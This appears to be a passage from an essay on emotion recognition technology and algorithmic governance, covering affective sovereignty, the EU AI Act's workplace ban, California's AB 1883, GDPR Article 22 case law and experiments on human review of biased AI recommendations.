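Inoshita (2026), in *Who Determines the Meaning of an Emotion?*, argues that the person who has an emotion should have the final say on what it means, even when a machine classifies it differently. R. S. Kim had earlier defended this principle, called "affective sovereignty", on ethical grounds. Inoshita tries to derive it from the limits of measurement.

Suppose five people read a message and label the writer's emotion. Two choose "confused", two "disappointed" and one "neutral", giving proportions of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Asking more people would show whether this split was a fluke. But if the whole population would divide in the same way, no number of extra readers could produce a single answer. Even the most popular label would then conflict with the judgement of

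1 − 0.4 = 0.6,

or 60% of readers. A program that reports "confused" with high confidence has not removed that disagreement.

Inoshita adds the premise that nobody should treat a device as the authority on something it cannot measure, just as nobody should use a scale marked in grams to settle a difference of half a gram. The authority then belongs to the person who has the emotion. She knows her own history and circumstances best, and a wrong label could distort how she understands herself, so she should be able to correct or reject it.

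However, this argument relies on disagreement among onlookers, which is not the same as uncertainty about the feeling. The writer of the message may know that she is disappointed even if onlookers disagree. Onlookers may also agree and be wrong. For example, a grieving employee may sound so cheerful on the phone that everyone would call her happy. Inoshita would allow a device limited authority in this case because onlookers hardly disagree, but the employee needs the right to correct the label at least as much as the writer does. The argument also gives no reason to limit Prégent's ideal system, which would not have to rely on onlookers' labels.

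Inoshita's idea that people take responsibility for what they make of their emotions is a better basis for the principle. It does not require people to be infallible about what they feel, so it could still hold if emotion recognition became accurate. The man who apologises while irritated can accept that the reading is correct and still stand by his apology.

In *Utilizing the Walla Emotion Model to Standardize Terminological Clarity*, Walla (2026) is much less willing to rely on what people say. He argues that putting a feeling into words "pollutes" it with social expectations and the limits of vocabulary, and he prefers physiological measures of the brain's rapid, unconscious evaluations. In research he cites, depressed people said they responded positively to pleasant pictures, but a physiological measure indicated more negative reactions than in healthy people.

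A doctor could learn something useful from such a discrepancy. But Walla distinguishes unconscious evaluations from feelings, which he defines as conscious, so a measurement of a patient's unconscious evaluations cannot by itself overrule her account of her feelings. The doctor could mention the result and let the patient say what it means to her. Having the final say on what a result means doesn't entitle someone to decide what is done about it. A lorry driver may sincerely say he feels alert, and his employer may still be right to stop him driving if his eyes keep closing.

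### Opaque systems and transparent people

Danaher objects to systems that citizens cannot understand. Prégent, whose chapter does not discuss Danaher, has almost the opposite concern, that systems may detect citizens' emotions too accurately.

Suppose a court uses an ideal emotion reader when a convicted man apologises to his victim before sentencing. Everyone knows it is running. A screen shows that he feels mostly fear and irritation and very little guilt, along with a plain-language explanation of which changes in his voice and pulse led to this result. The legislature has published the rules, and the man may respond before the judge decides.

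This arrangement avoids hiddenness, meets Danaher's demand that people be able to understand the procedure, and gives the man a chance to take part. Prégent's objection remains, because the judge still weighs the reading against the man's apology. The explanation may even make matters worse, since a judge who understands how the system reached its result has more reason to believe it. Prégent says explanations and human review of individual decisions are not enough, because an institution that treats readings as privileged evidence of sincerity has already compromised the reviewer's judgement.

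An accurate but opaque emotion reader would raise both concerns. Under Danaher's mixed account of legitimacy, the loss of meaningful apologies could also count as a bad outcome. But someone who checked only whether citizens could understand the system would miss that loss.

Even if emotion recognition correctly identified the man's fear, the court would still have to decide what to conclude from it, since he may be afraid of prison, of the victim's anger or of what he has discovered about himself.

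### The case for accurate readers

A defender could answer that judges already watch defendants' faces and that people are poor at reading emotions this way. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, asked 123 social media users to label the emotions in 729 of their own posts, then asked other people and language models to label the same posts. Against the writers' own labels, people who shared the writer's age group, gender and race had an F1 score of 0.32 out of 1, while those who differed in at least two of these respects scored 0.28. The language models averaged 0.40. Judges may therefore be worse at reading defendants whose backgrounds differ from their own, though the study used posts rather than faces.

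Real models may learn people's prejudices along with their skills. *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases* reports that when GPT-4o judged people's characters from their faces, it chose the face that human biases would predict about 81% of the time for positive traits and 72% for negative ones. An ideal emotion reader would, by definition, not misread people in this way, so a better reply to the defender is that judges should give demeanour less weight if it misleads them. They could instead ask whether the man has paid compensation or sought treatment, which fits Prégent's view that conduct over time shows commitment better than a momentary feeling does.

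Judges may form an impression of a defendant regardless of the rules, and accurate emotion recognition could help a remorseful man whose face shows nothing, who might ask for it himself. But if remorseful defendants regularly volunteered, judges might become suspicious of anyone who refused, and the choice would no longer be free.

Medical uses are easier to defend. Prégent's thesis mentions systems that help doctors diagnose depression, dementia and Parkinson's disease, and others that help people who have trouble expressing or recognising emotions. Farina accepts that an app could benefit patients by warning them of an emotion they want to control. In such cases the person usually wants the help, and the result need not go to anyone who might use it against them. If illness has stiffened a man's face, a device that conveyed his warmth when he chose would even restore the kind of expression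 Prégent wants to protect.

Prégent also concedes that exposing hidden feelings may sometimes prevent harm, for example when someone pretends to care about a vulnerable person to exploit her. She would consider closer scrutiny in narrowly defined, high-stakes settings that already have independent standards of evidence and institutional accountability, as long as it did not spread to ordinary life. She lists lie detection, border control and policing among the especially tempting uses. The state can detain people or turn them away in these settings, so her exception could allow some of the systems to which Danaher's demand for understandable procedures applies most strongly.

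## Resistance by law: bans on emotion recognition at work

The European Union and California have passed laws that forbid employers to use AI to infer how workers feel. The EU's ban also covers schools and universities. Such a ban counts as resistance in Danaher's sense because it blocks a system without helping people understand it. These laws test his 2016 argument that resistance was usually the wrong response to algocracy.

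### Danaher's case against resistance

Danaher discusses resistance mainly through Morozov, who is also his source for the phrase "invisible barbed wire". Morozov wants people to make the spread of algorithmic systems a political issue and to sabotage the systems to defend democratic values. Danaher isn't sure that people could or should do this across the whole range of public decisions.

Danaher's practical doubt is about the devices that supply the data, which are everywhere and becoming harder to notice. He admits that these two properties sound incompatible, but people stop paying attention to things they use every day. They may know that a phone or a bank card produces data but rarely think about what someone else could do with it. Anyone who wanted to keep data from the tax office's software would have to persuade people to give up cards and bank accounts.

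The moral doubt matters more to him. Opacity is one drawback of an algorithmic system, and we have to weigh it against the system's benefits. Smart electricity grids, which rely on constant monitoring, help suppliers make better use of renewable energy. Tax agencies are often short of staff, and their inspectors can't always see connections between separate pools of financial data. Software can search those pools continuously and recommend audits, and the money these recover pays for public services.

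These examples show that dismantling algorithmic systems in general would be foolish. They give much less reason to keep any particular system, since a country can ban lie detectors and still keep its smart grid.

Danaher also considers a benefit of automation other than better results. Zarsky, the legal scholar who distinguished interpretable from non-interpretable systems, argues that automation can protect minorities from biased officials. For example, a customs officer might unknowingly search members of one ethnic group more often than the evidence justifies. A program that used only relevant evidence would treat them more fairly. Zarsky also suggests that some of the unease about automation comes from a privileged majority who prefer human officials because they can rely on those officials to favour them.

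Danaher doesn't endorse this argument. He accepts the reply, which Zarsky has also acknowledged, that software can reproduce human biases. Programmers have to break a task into steps and then turn the steps into code, and their prejudices can affect both stages. But Danaher thinks careful designers may be able to filter out or reduce the bias. If so, automated systems could be fairer as well as more accurate, and people who dismantled them would lose both advantages.

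The evidence on emotion recognition supports Danaher's caution more than Zarsky's optimism. The programs that Rhue tested were biased against Black basketball players, even though no official exercised any discretion. But Rhue could discover this bias by running a set of photographs through the software, which is easier than testing a supervisor for bias.

### What the EU banned

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, prohibits companies and public bodies from selling or using AI to "infer emotions of a natural person" in workplaces and educational institutions. It makes exceptions for medical and safety purposes.

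The ban on inferring emotions at work has applied since February 2025. According to the European Commission's *AI Act*, an official overview of the law, the Act prohibits nine practices, and eight of the prohibitions, including this one, took effect that month. A 2026 amendment known as the Omnibus added the ninth, which covers AI that generates sexual images of people without their consent and takes effect in December 2026. The Omnibus also delayed the rules for "high-risk" systems, which the Act permits under conditions, but it did not affect the workplace ban. Headlines such as Computerworld's *EU udskyder vigtige AI-deadlines efter pres* (2026), which announced the postponement of important deadlines, could give the false impression that the whole Act was on hold.

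The prohibition does not mention biometric data, but the Act's definition of an emotion recognition system does, and the Commission interprets the ban in line with that definition. Denmark's Agency for Digital Government (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen) follows this interpretation. Its guidance, *Vejledning om forbud mod AI, der udleder følelser på arbejdspladser og uddannelsesinstitutioner*, quotes the Act's definition of biometric data: personal data that results from technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, such as a facial image. Unlike the GDPR's definition, this one does not require that the data could identify the person. Facial expressions and tone of voice therefore count as biometric data, but the content of an email does not.

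This leaves a large gap. A call centre cannot legally use software that detects an employee's frustration from the pitch of her voice. But if it transcribes her calls and uses a language model to judge from the transcript how frustrated she is, that system probably falls outside the ban because it relies on her words. The two systems could produce the same score and have the same effect on her annual review. The gap matters more than it would have a decade ago, since language models can now infer a good deal about people's attitudes from text. The GDPR and other laws still apply to the second system, and the Act classes AI for managing workers as high-risk.

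The ban also depends on the difference between observing an expression and inferring an emotion. Biometric Update's *EU issues guidelines clarifying banned AI uses* gives an example from the Commission's February 2025 guidelines. Software that detects a smile is not recognising an emotion unless it also infers that the person is happy. Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Forbudt brug af AI*, a one-page summary for the public, classes joy, grief and embarrassment as emotions, but tiredness and pain as physical states.

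The ban sensibly allows systems that detect tiredness, so a haulage company can use a camera to detect when a driver is falling asleep. Its treatment of smiles is harder to defend. The ban would let a hotel count how often its receptionists smiled at guests and include the total in their appraisals, as long as the software didn't infer their feelings. This would avoid the doubtful inference from smiling to happiness, but the receptionists would have as much reason to force a smile as they would under an emotion recognition system, and that pressure is what made people object to the monitoring.

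### The exceptions and the people outside the ban

The Commission reads the medical and safety exceptions narrowly in its guidelines. The medical exception covers treatment and similar uses, and does not allow an employer to monitor its staff's general stress levels or look for signs of burnout. "Safety" means protecting life and health, so a shop could not use the exception to look for nervous employees who might be stealing. The guidelines do not bind the courts, which could interpret the exceptions differently.

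A broad exception would be easy to exploit, since software companies already present emotion monitoring as care for employees. Scott (2026), in *EU AI Act Shock*, describes "agent wellbeing" dashboards that use each call centre worker's voice to choose an emoji face to show beside her name. He argues that these products have been illegal in the EU since the ban took effect and that vendors were still selling them in April 2026. His article is an opinion piece in the trade press and doesn't measure how many companies use them, but it shows why a label such as "wellbeing" can't be enough to make a product legal.

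Under the narrow reading, an employee who wanted a private warning that she sounded strained might not be able to get one from her employer. Legislators could have allowed such warnings on condition that the result went only to her, but an inspector would then have to check where every result went.

The Commission applies the ban to job applicants, so an employer in the EU could not use the facial analysis that HireVue sold in 2019. The ban does not cover customers, because it protects people at work and in education. BusinessWorld's *EU lays out guidelines on misuse of AI by employers, websites and police* reports that employers may not use webcams or voice recognition to track employees' emotions, but a call centre may analyse callers' voices for anger if it complies with privacy law.

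If Budapest Bank ran its system today, the AI Act would let it rank callers by how angry they sounded but forbid it to estimate the emotions of the employees who answered, even though both voices are on the same recording. A manager who knows which callers were angry can easily look up who spoke to them, so an employee with many angry callers could get a poor rating without any software having analysed her voice.

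### Penalties and the Danish inspections

A company that breaks the ban faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The two limits are equal at a turnover of

€35 million / 0.07 = €500 million.

A company with a turnover of €2 billion could therefore face a fine of up to €140 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two figures. Budapest Bank's fine under the GDPR was about €650,000. Regulators seldom impose the maximum, but the possibility may be enough to make a large employer question its software supplier. It has reason to do so, because a regulator can act against an organisation that uses prohibited AI without knowing it, as the law firm Holla warns in *The AI Act explained* (2025).

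National authorities enforce the ban, and member states had until 2 August 2025 to appoint them. Denmark was the first to pass the necessary legislation, on 8 May 2025, according to PPC Land's *Denmark sets precedent with early AI Act implementation legislation*. Its digital agency supervises five of the AI Act's prohibitions, including the one on emotions, and its data protection authority supervises those on predicting crimes and on sorting people by biometric data, according to Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Hovedvejledning om de forbudte former for AI-praksis efter AI-forordningens artikel 5*. The court administration has responsibilities for the courts.

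Under the Danish law, a company can be fined for using prohibited AI, refusing the authorities' inspectors access to its premises, obstructing a technical examination of a system or ignoring an order to stop, according to Retsinformation, the country's official database of legislation. Inspectors need the power to examine a system because an emotion feature may be a single setting in software that a call centre otherwise uses legally.

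In September 2026 Digitaliseringsstyrelsen announced in *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026) that it had finished its first inspections. They apparently included telemarketing companies, a sensible place to look for emotion recognition because sales calls produce many recordings and employers in the industry have an interest in how their staff sound. However, the agency also supervises the ban on manipulative AI, which is just as relevant to telephone sales. The inspections therefore show that a regulator has begun to check for prohibited practices, but they are not evidence that Danish employers were reading their workers' emotions or that they had stopped.

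Public enforcement seems to have started slowly. Scott, writing more than a year after the ban took effect, described a €35 million fine as something still to come. Budapest Bank's emotion analysis had ended years earlier under the GDPR, without a specific ban, but NAIH had to show that the bank had not properly weighed its interests against those of its employees and customers. An employer with better lawyers might have written a more convincing assessment. Under the AI Act, a regulator needs to show only that the employer used AI to infer its workers' emotions from biometric data and that no exception applied.

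### Borders and police

The ban does not protect travellers or suspects. The Act forbids a border force from using a camera to infer its own guards' emotions, but allows it to use one to infer the emotions of the people they question. The Commission's overview lists emotion recognition as a high-risk use, and the Act's own list also includes polygraphs and similar tools used by police, migration and border authorities. A system like iBorderCtrl would probably be high-risk on both grounds.

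Developers of high-risk systems must document how the systems work, test their accuracy and design them so that people can supervise them. These rules could have filled one of the gaps in iBorderCtrl's trials, which reportedly did not measure how often the lie detector was wrong, but the Act exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research, and iBorderCtrl's partners described it as research. Authorities will register systems for policing and border control in a non-public part of the EU's database, so Breyer, who spent years trying to obtain iBorderCtrl's documents, would still have trouble finding out which systems a border force was using.

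The Omnibus delayed the high-risk rules, which were originally due to apply from August 2026. The Council of the EU (2026) describes the changes as targeted and meant to solve practical problems in applying the Act. The delay makes little difference to employers' use of emotion recognition, because the ban already applies to them. However, it prolongs the period in which a border force could use such a system on travellers without meeting the Act's conditions.

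Some police uses may be illegal for another reason. The Act prohibits authorities from predicting whether a person will commit a crime solely by profiling them or assessing their personality. Stadium guards who treated a Vibraimage score as sufficient proof that someone was about to commit an offence might break this rule. They probably would not break it if they combined the score with verifiable facts, such as a report that the person had threatened another fan.

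The EU's reasons for banning emotion recognition at work apply just as well at the border. The Danish agency attributes the ban to the technology's unreliability and the risk of surveillance and discrimination. The preamble to the Act adds that employers and schools have much more power than the people they would be assessing. The software is no more reliable when a border guard uses it, and a traveller who needs permission to enter a country has very little power over the official who decides.

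One fair argument for treating workplaces and borders differently is that a worker might face the software all day for years, while a traveller faces it for a few minutes. Another is that preventing smuggling or terrorism matters more than improving customer service, but this would justify using a system only if it worked, and the evidence for the existing ones is poor. It would be more consistent to ban them at borders too, with an exception for any system that independent tests had shown to be accurate, though Prégent would object even to that exception.

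### California's AB 1883

California's law covers fewer people than the EU's but a wider range of data. Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1883 on 30 September 2026, after the Assembly approved the final version by 56 votes to 8. Under the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026), employers may not use a "workplace surveillance tool" with AI on their employees to recognise, infer or predict anyone's emotional state, or to collect neural data, meaning measurements of nervous system activity.

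The bill was much broader when the legislature first debated it. In March, it protected independent contractors as well as employees, according to a committee analysis for the California Legislature. The May version, described in the California Legislature's *AB 1883 (Bryan)* (2026), also restricted facial recognition and barred employers from drawing inferences from the way people walk or about legally protected activities. The final version contains none of these provisions. The California Hospital Association, which opposed the bill, reports in its *Bill Tracker* that Senate amendments also removed workers' right to sue.

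The changes to the safety clause may matter most. In an April analysis, the California State Assembly called the practices "particularly invasive and scientifically questionable" and explained that employers could use surveillance tools for safety only if the tools did not infer emotions. The final text drops that condition and allows an employer to use a surveillance tool "to ensure safety". An employer could argue that this permits it to scan warehouse workers' faces for anger to prevent fights. A court might reject that argument because it would exempt much of what the law bans, but the law does not define safety, and no guidelines like the Commission's narrow the term.

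The table compares the two laws.

| | EU AI Act | California AB 1883 |
|---|---|---|
| Protects | Workers, job applicants, pupils and students | Employees |
| Data | Biometric data, such as face and voice | Anything a workplace surveillance tool collects, including messages |
| Exceptions | Medical and safety purposes | Safety; some aircraft, defence and space work |
| Maximum penalty | €35 million or 7% of turnover | $500 for each violation, besides other remedies |
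| Applies from | February 2025 | Probably 1 January 2027 |

California's law covers text, which the EU's ban does not. It defines a surveillance tool to include any system that collects employees' communications, so an employer that used a language model to rate staff frustration from emails would break the law. The law exempts aircraft, defence and space work only where an employer reasonably needs the tool to comply with a federal law or contract.

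However, the law defines an employee as a person whom an employer employs, which seems to leave out job applicants. It also leaves out drivers and couriers whom a platform treats as independent contractors. An app already supervises much of what these workers do, and Muldoon and Raekstad had them in mind when they wrote about algorithmic domination.

The deterrent effect of the penalty depends on how courts count violations, which the law does not explain. Suppose a call centre monitors the emotions of 200 employees. If each employee counts once, the maximum penalty is

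200 × $500 = $100,000.

If each employee counts again on each of 250 working days, it is

200 × 250 × $500 = $25 million.

A large company could treat the smaller sum as a business expense. Courts can also award punitive damages and legal costs, and order an employer to stop. But employees have no right to sue, so they mostly depend on the state's Labor Commissioner or a public prosecutor to bring a case, even though employees may receive the penalty if it succeeds.

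California's laws generally take effect on the following 1 January, as *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments* explains, so nobody has been able to enforce this one yet. It is one of a group of laws that, according to Johnson (2026) in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*, limit the use of AI to fire, overrule or watch workers. Merchant (2026), in *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US*, says they are among the only such laws in the country.

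### Whether a narrow ban escapes Danaher's objections

Much of Danaher's practical objection does not apply to a ban on one use. Employers can keep webcams and microphones in their offices and only have to stop using them to infer emotions. Employers are also much easier to regulate than a technology, because they have addresses, buy their software under contracts and have money to lose.

A ban does not make hidden systems easier to notice. NAIH discovered Budapest Bank's emotion analysis only because of a separate case. Employees can report a violation only if they know about it, so a ban works much better if employers must also disclose what their monitoring software does, or if inspectors check without waiting for a complaint, as they have begun to do in Denmark.

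A ban has one advantage over explanations. Chomanski worried that people would need time and technical skill to understand the systems that judge them, but a call centre employee doesn't have to understand a neural network to benefit from a rule that forbids her employer to use one on her. She and her colleagues can also debate whether the rule is good, which is closer to the participation Danaher wants than a list of weighted vocal features would be.

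The moral objection is also weaker, because a narrow ban loses few benefits. It doesn't affect smart grids or tax software, and its exceptions preserve the most valuable uses of emotion recognition at work. Danaher argued that the need to weigh losses against gains gives us some reason to reject resistance, but legislators can weigh them for one use at a time. If a technology intrudes on people's inner lives and is often wrong, the case for banning it is fairly clear.

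That result could change if emotion recognition became reliable. The Danish agency would lose the first of its reasons for the ban, and employers would ask legislators to repeal it. Defenders of the ban would then have to rely on the imbalance of power between employers and workers, or on Prégent's argument that accurate readings would cause harms of their own.

Zarsky's objection still partly applies. If an employer cannot legally use software to judge whether an employee sounds hostile, a supervisor might make that judgement instead, and might be prejudiced. Neither law addresses this risk. But under a ban on inferring emotions, an employer that wants to limit a supervisor's discretion can still use software to measure something more relevant than hostility, such as whether the employee solved the customer's problem.

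So a ban can work against particular systems, but Danaher's argument mainly shows that bans can't be the response to all of them. The European ban also leaves out the cases that concerned him most. He was writing about public decisions, and the ban covers public employers and state schools but not police interviews or border checks, where the state uses its coercive power most directly. Governments also claim the largest benefits and keep the most secrets in these cases, as he would have predicted.

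The people these laws leave exposed are often the least able to change them. The California Labor Federation, an alliance of unions, sponsored AB 1883 and could speak for workers who vote in the state, but contractors still lost their protection as the bill went through the legislature. Travellers from outside the EU have no vote and no comparable organisation to argue for them.

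## Accommodation by human review: the European right to contest automated decisions

Human review keeps an algorithmic system in use but lets a person check and overturn its decisions. European law has included a version of this remedy since 1995. Human review is the first accommodation Danaher considers, though he says it is also partly a form of resistance, presumably because a reviewer who can override a system can also stop it from having any effect.

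### Due process for automated decisions

Danaher starts with Article 15 of the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive, which gave people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based "solely on automated processing" meant to evaluate things such as their creditworthiness, conduct or performance at work. People could give up the right in a contract, and governments could override it if they protected the person's legitimate interests in another way.

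He also discusses two proposals from the United States. Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale wanted regulators to oversee credit-scoring algorithms and the public to be able to see how they worked. They said there was no credible evidence that this would lead borrowers to game the scores. Kate Crawford and Jason Schultz proposed a broader right to "procedural data due process", consisting of notice, a fair hearing and review by an impartial adjudicator. Under their proposal, the tax office would have to tell the café owner that software had picked out her return. She could then examine the evidence and the logic the software had applied to it, and appeal to a court.

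Danaher doubts that review can preserve both the benefits of algorithms and people's ability to understand and take part in decisions. Nobody can usefully review a non-interpretable system, and a law allowing only interpretable systems would be especially hard to introduce once non-interpretable ones dominated.

Danaher thinks that if a system can be reviewed, power will pass to the experts who explain it. Few citizens could follow the explanation unaided, and judges would depend on experts too. Neither group would be confident enough to challenge what the experts told them, so epistocracy, or rule by experts, would replace algocracy.

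Danaher acknowledges that people already rely on experts for most public decisions. But he argues that this is a compromise we should overcome if we can, and that data-mining may widen the gap between the people who control the systems and everyone else.

His worry about experts seems exaggerated for large court cases. Judges who are not doctors decide medical negligence claims by hearing an expert from each side and asking where the two disagree. But someone refused a phone contract can't afford an expert, and many automated decisions have similarly small stakes.

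### Article 22 of the GDPR

The GDPR replaced the 1995 directive in 2018. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, is authorised by law, or is based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must let the person give her point of view, contest the decision and have a human intervene. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain its own suitable safeguards.

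The word "solely" limits this right considerably. If the tax office's software selects the café owner and an inspector then decides to audit her, Article 22 may not apply, even if the inspector accepts nearly everything the software recommends. European data protection authorities say in their guidelines that token human involvement does not avoid the rule, but an outsider will find it hard to tell whether an official thought about a case or just clicked "approve".

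Article 22 also does not give people the impartial adjudicator that Crawford and Schultz wanted. The person who intervenes acts for the organisation that made the decision, and may well be a colleague of whoever chose the software. Anyone who wants an impartial adjudicator has to complain to a data protection authority or go to court.

The European Commission proposed weakening Article 22 in November 2025, in a bill separate from the Omnibus that amended the AI Act. Under the proposal, an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, warned that this would move Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* later reported that a draft compromise between the member states no longer included the change. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus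 negotiating stance* reported that the member states settled their negotiating position in October 2026, but that the European Parliament had not yet agreed on its own. Article 22 was therefore still in force unchanged.

### When a score is itself a decision

SCHUFA is a German company that predicts how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the resulting scores to lenders. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and demanded that it erase some entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined its method in general terms, but refused to disclose which factors it had used or how it had weighted them, because these were trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

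If this was right, nobody had to explain the refusal properly, because SCHUFA had made no decision and the lender didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The Court of Justice of the EU (2023) closed this gap by ruling that a score can itself be an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the applicant's score was too low. Producing the score was therefore a decision that significantly affected her, and Article 22 prohibited it unless an exception applied. The judges left the German court to determine whether German law provided one.

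The ruling also made the right easier to enforce. The Court of Justice of the EU described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so a company can break it even if nobody has objected, for example because people don't know that a score exists.

Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the judges relied on the German court's description of how lenders behave. They did not say how often a bank must follow a score before it "draws strongly" on it. A bank that refused 95% of applicants with low scores would probably meet the test, but one that refused 60% might not. A rejected applicant has no access to these figures and would need a regulator or a court to obtain them.

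The same reasoning could apply to job interviews. If employers almost never interview anyone from the bottom band of a vendor's ranking, a low score is in effect a rejection, whatever the vendor says about who makes the final decision. But SCHUFA produced its scores on its own account, while an interview vendor may simply be processing data on the employer's instructions. The employer would then be responsible for both the score and the rejection, and a court would have to decide whether its recruiters had played any real part in the decision.

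In the Budapest Bank case, which came before this ruling, the Hungarian authority could not establish that the rule on fully automated decisions applied. A regulator investigating a similar system today would have good reason to ask how closely managers followed the software when rating staff. How closely they followed it when choosing which customers to call back would matter less, because an extra phone call from a bank rarely affects anyone significantly.

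### What explanation a company owes

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her credit as insufficient. When she asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting", and sent her a score that suggested her credit was very good.

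A court in Vienna appointed an expert to help it decide what else the company had to tell her. The expert wanted the company to disclose the personal data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value it had given her for each factor, and the ranges within which people received the same value. The expert also wanted it to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

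The Court of Justice of the EU set a different standard in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), holding that people have a genuine right to an explanation of how an automated decision works and of its result. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, clearly enough for the person to understand which of her data it used and how. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The judges suggested it could be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, which Pamuk criticises for teaching people to comply with a rule they can't judge.

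Dun & Bradstreet also had to explain why the result it sent the woman differed from the one the phone company had apparently received. This part of the ruling may be especially useful in practice, because even a clear explanation of the wrong score would be useless.

The company had claimed that its method was a trade secret, and Austrian law generally denied people access to information if disclosure would reveal a trade secret. The Court of Justice of the EU rejected such a general exclusion. A company that claims secrecy must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. This resembles Lazar's proposal that officials with a good reason for secrecy should explain themselves privately to the public's representatives.

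The judgment answers part of Danaher's objection about systems too complex to review, because it holds that complexity does not excuse a company from giving an explanation. If a company cannot explain how its model treated someone, it seems to follow that the company cannot lawfully use the model for such decisions, though the judges do not say so. European law may therefore be moving in practice towards requiring interpretable systems, a requirement Danaher thought powerful interests would resist.

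The case supports his objection about experts. The Vienna court needed an expert to decide what the company should disclose, and most of the expert's list would have meant little to the woman. The Court of Justice of the EU says she should receive an explanation she can follow without an expert, but she could follow it without knowing whether it is true. The Vienna court had worried that companies could supply false information. To find out whether the company had really used the rule it described, she would still depend on an authority or a court, which would probably depend on someone who could read the code.

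### Oversight and explanation under the AI Act

The AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems while they are in use, not just after someone complains. Providers must design these systems so that overseers can understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it. Organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Overseers must also be made aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

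The Act partly fills the gap left by the word "solely" in the GDPR by adding a right to an explanation. The right covers significant decisions that an organisation bases on most kinds of high-risk system, even if a human made the final decision. The person affected can ask for a clear account of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. An applicant whose recruiter read her score before rejecting her could therefore ask what part the score played. The right does not give her a new hearing or require anyone to reconsider the decision.

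For uses such as hiring, staff management and credit, the Omnibus postponed the duties of providers and users to December 2027. The member states gave the Omnibus final approval in June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The right to an explanation is in another part of the Act, but it applies only to systems classified as high-risk, so it is doubtful whether anyone can rely on it before December 2027.

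### Whether reviewers correct the software

All these rules assume that a person will notice when software is wrong or unfair. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested this assumption with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The study came from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service.

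The researchers first needed applicants whose performance they knew, so they gave 528 members of the public two tasks. The first stood in for doing a job, and participants added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. The second stood in for repaying a loan, and participants received game money worth about €4.30, which tripled in value, and decided how much to send back. The researchers used the results to train models that predicted who would do well. A "fair" version used age, education, income and an interview score, and a "generic" version also used gender and nationality.

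Each professional then chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs and was paid according to how one of the chosen applicants had performed. Of the 1,411 professionals, 460 decided without AI, 474 saw recommendations from the fair version and 477 saw recommendations from the generic one, which strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The screen showed how each characteristic had affected an applicant's grade. The researchers told participants which version they were using, and warned those with the generic version that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

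The warning did not make people more sceptical, since they were as likely to follow the generic version as the fair one. Professionals who decided alone tended to favour women over men. Those given the fair version showed no such preference, and those given the generic version discriminated against women. The generic version also led people to discriminate against Italians, and the fair one did not reduce bias based on nationality.

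Yet the participants did not follow the software closely. Even when it graded one applicant two points higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following it, but as a group they earned no more with AI than without. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that people were too reluctant to trust the software. They also found that people overrode it partly because of their own prejudices. Reviewers can therefore ignore much of a system's useful advice and still be influenced by its bias.

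An American experiment found that people followed such advice much more readily. According to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, researchers at the University of Washington asked participants in each of four rounds to choose three of five candidates to interview. The four qualified candidates in each round had equal credentials, and names or affiliations signalled their race. The first round had no AI advice, and later rounds gave simulated recommendations with no bias, moderate bias or severe bias. Participants followed biased recommendations 90% of the time, according to TechRepublic's *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*. Bias fell by 13% when participants first took a test of their own unconscious associations.

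The difference between 55% and 90% may come largely from the tasks. The American participants had little reason to reject a recommendation when the qualified candidates were equally good, while the European professionals were comparing people with different incomes, education and interview scores. Both experiments show that human review does not reliably remove a system's bias. Ben Green had reached a similar conclusion in 2022 after reviewing 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. He found that people were generally unable to do what the policies required, and warned that their presence could make a flawed system look acceptable.

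None of this research directly tests the right to contest a decision. The participants were choosing between applicants, not reviewing complaints. Reviews prompted by a complaint could well work better than routine supervision, because the reviewer has a specific reason to look for a mistake and the person complaining may supply facts that the software did not have.

But the follow-up interviews in the European study suggest a problem with reviews inside a company. The 13 professionals who took part put their employer's interests above their own view of fairness and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also said they needed clearer guidance on when to override the software, and feedback on whether the resulting decisions had been right.

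### Contesting an "engagement" score

Feedback of that kind is especially hard to get when software judges an inner state. Suppose a call centre analyses an employee's voice on 40 calls a month and scores each call from 0 to 100 for "engagement". Anyone who averages below 60 automatically loses that month's bonus. The EU's ban on inferring workers' emotions would probably make this illegal, so suppose the call centre is in a country that has copied Article 22 but not the ban. The employee averages 50.75 and contests the decision.

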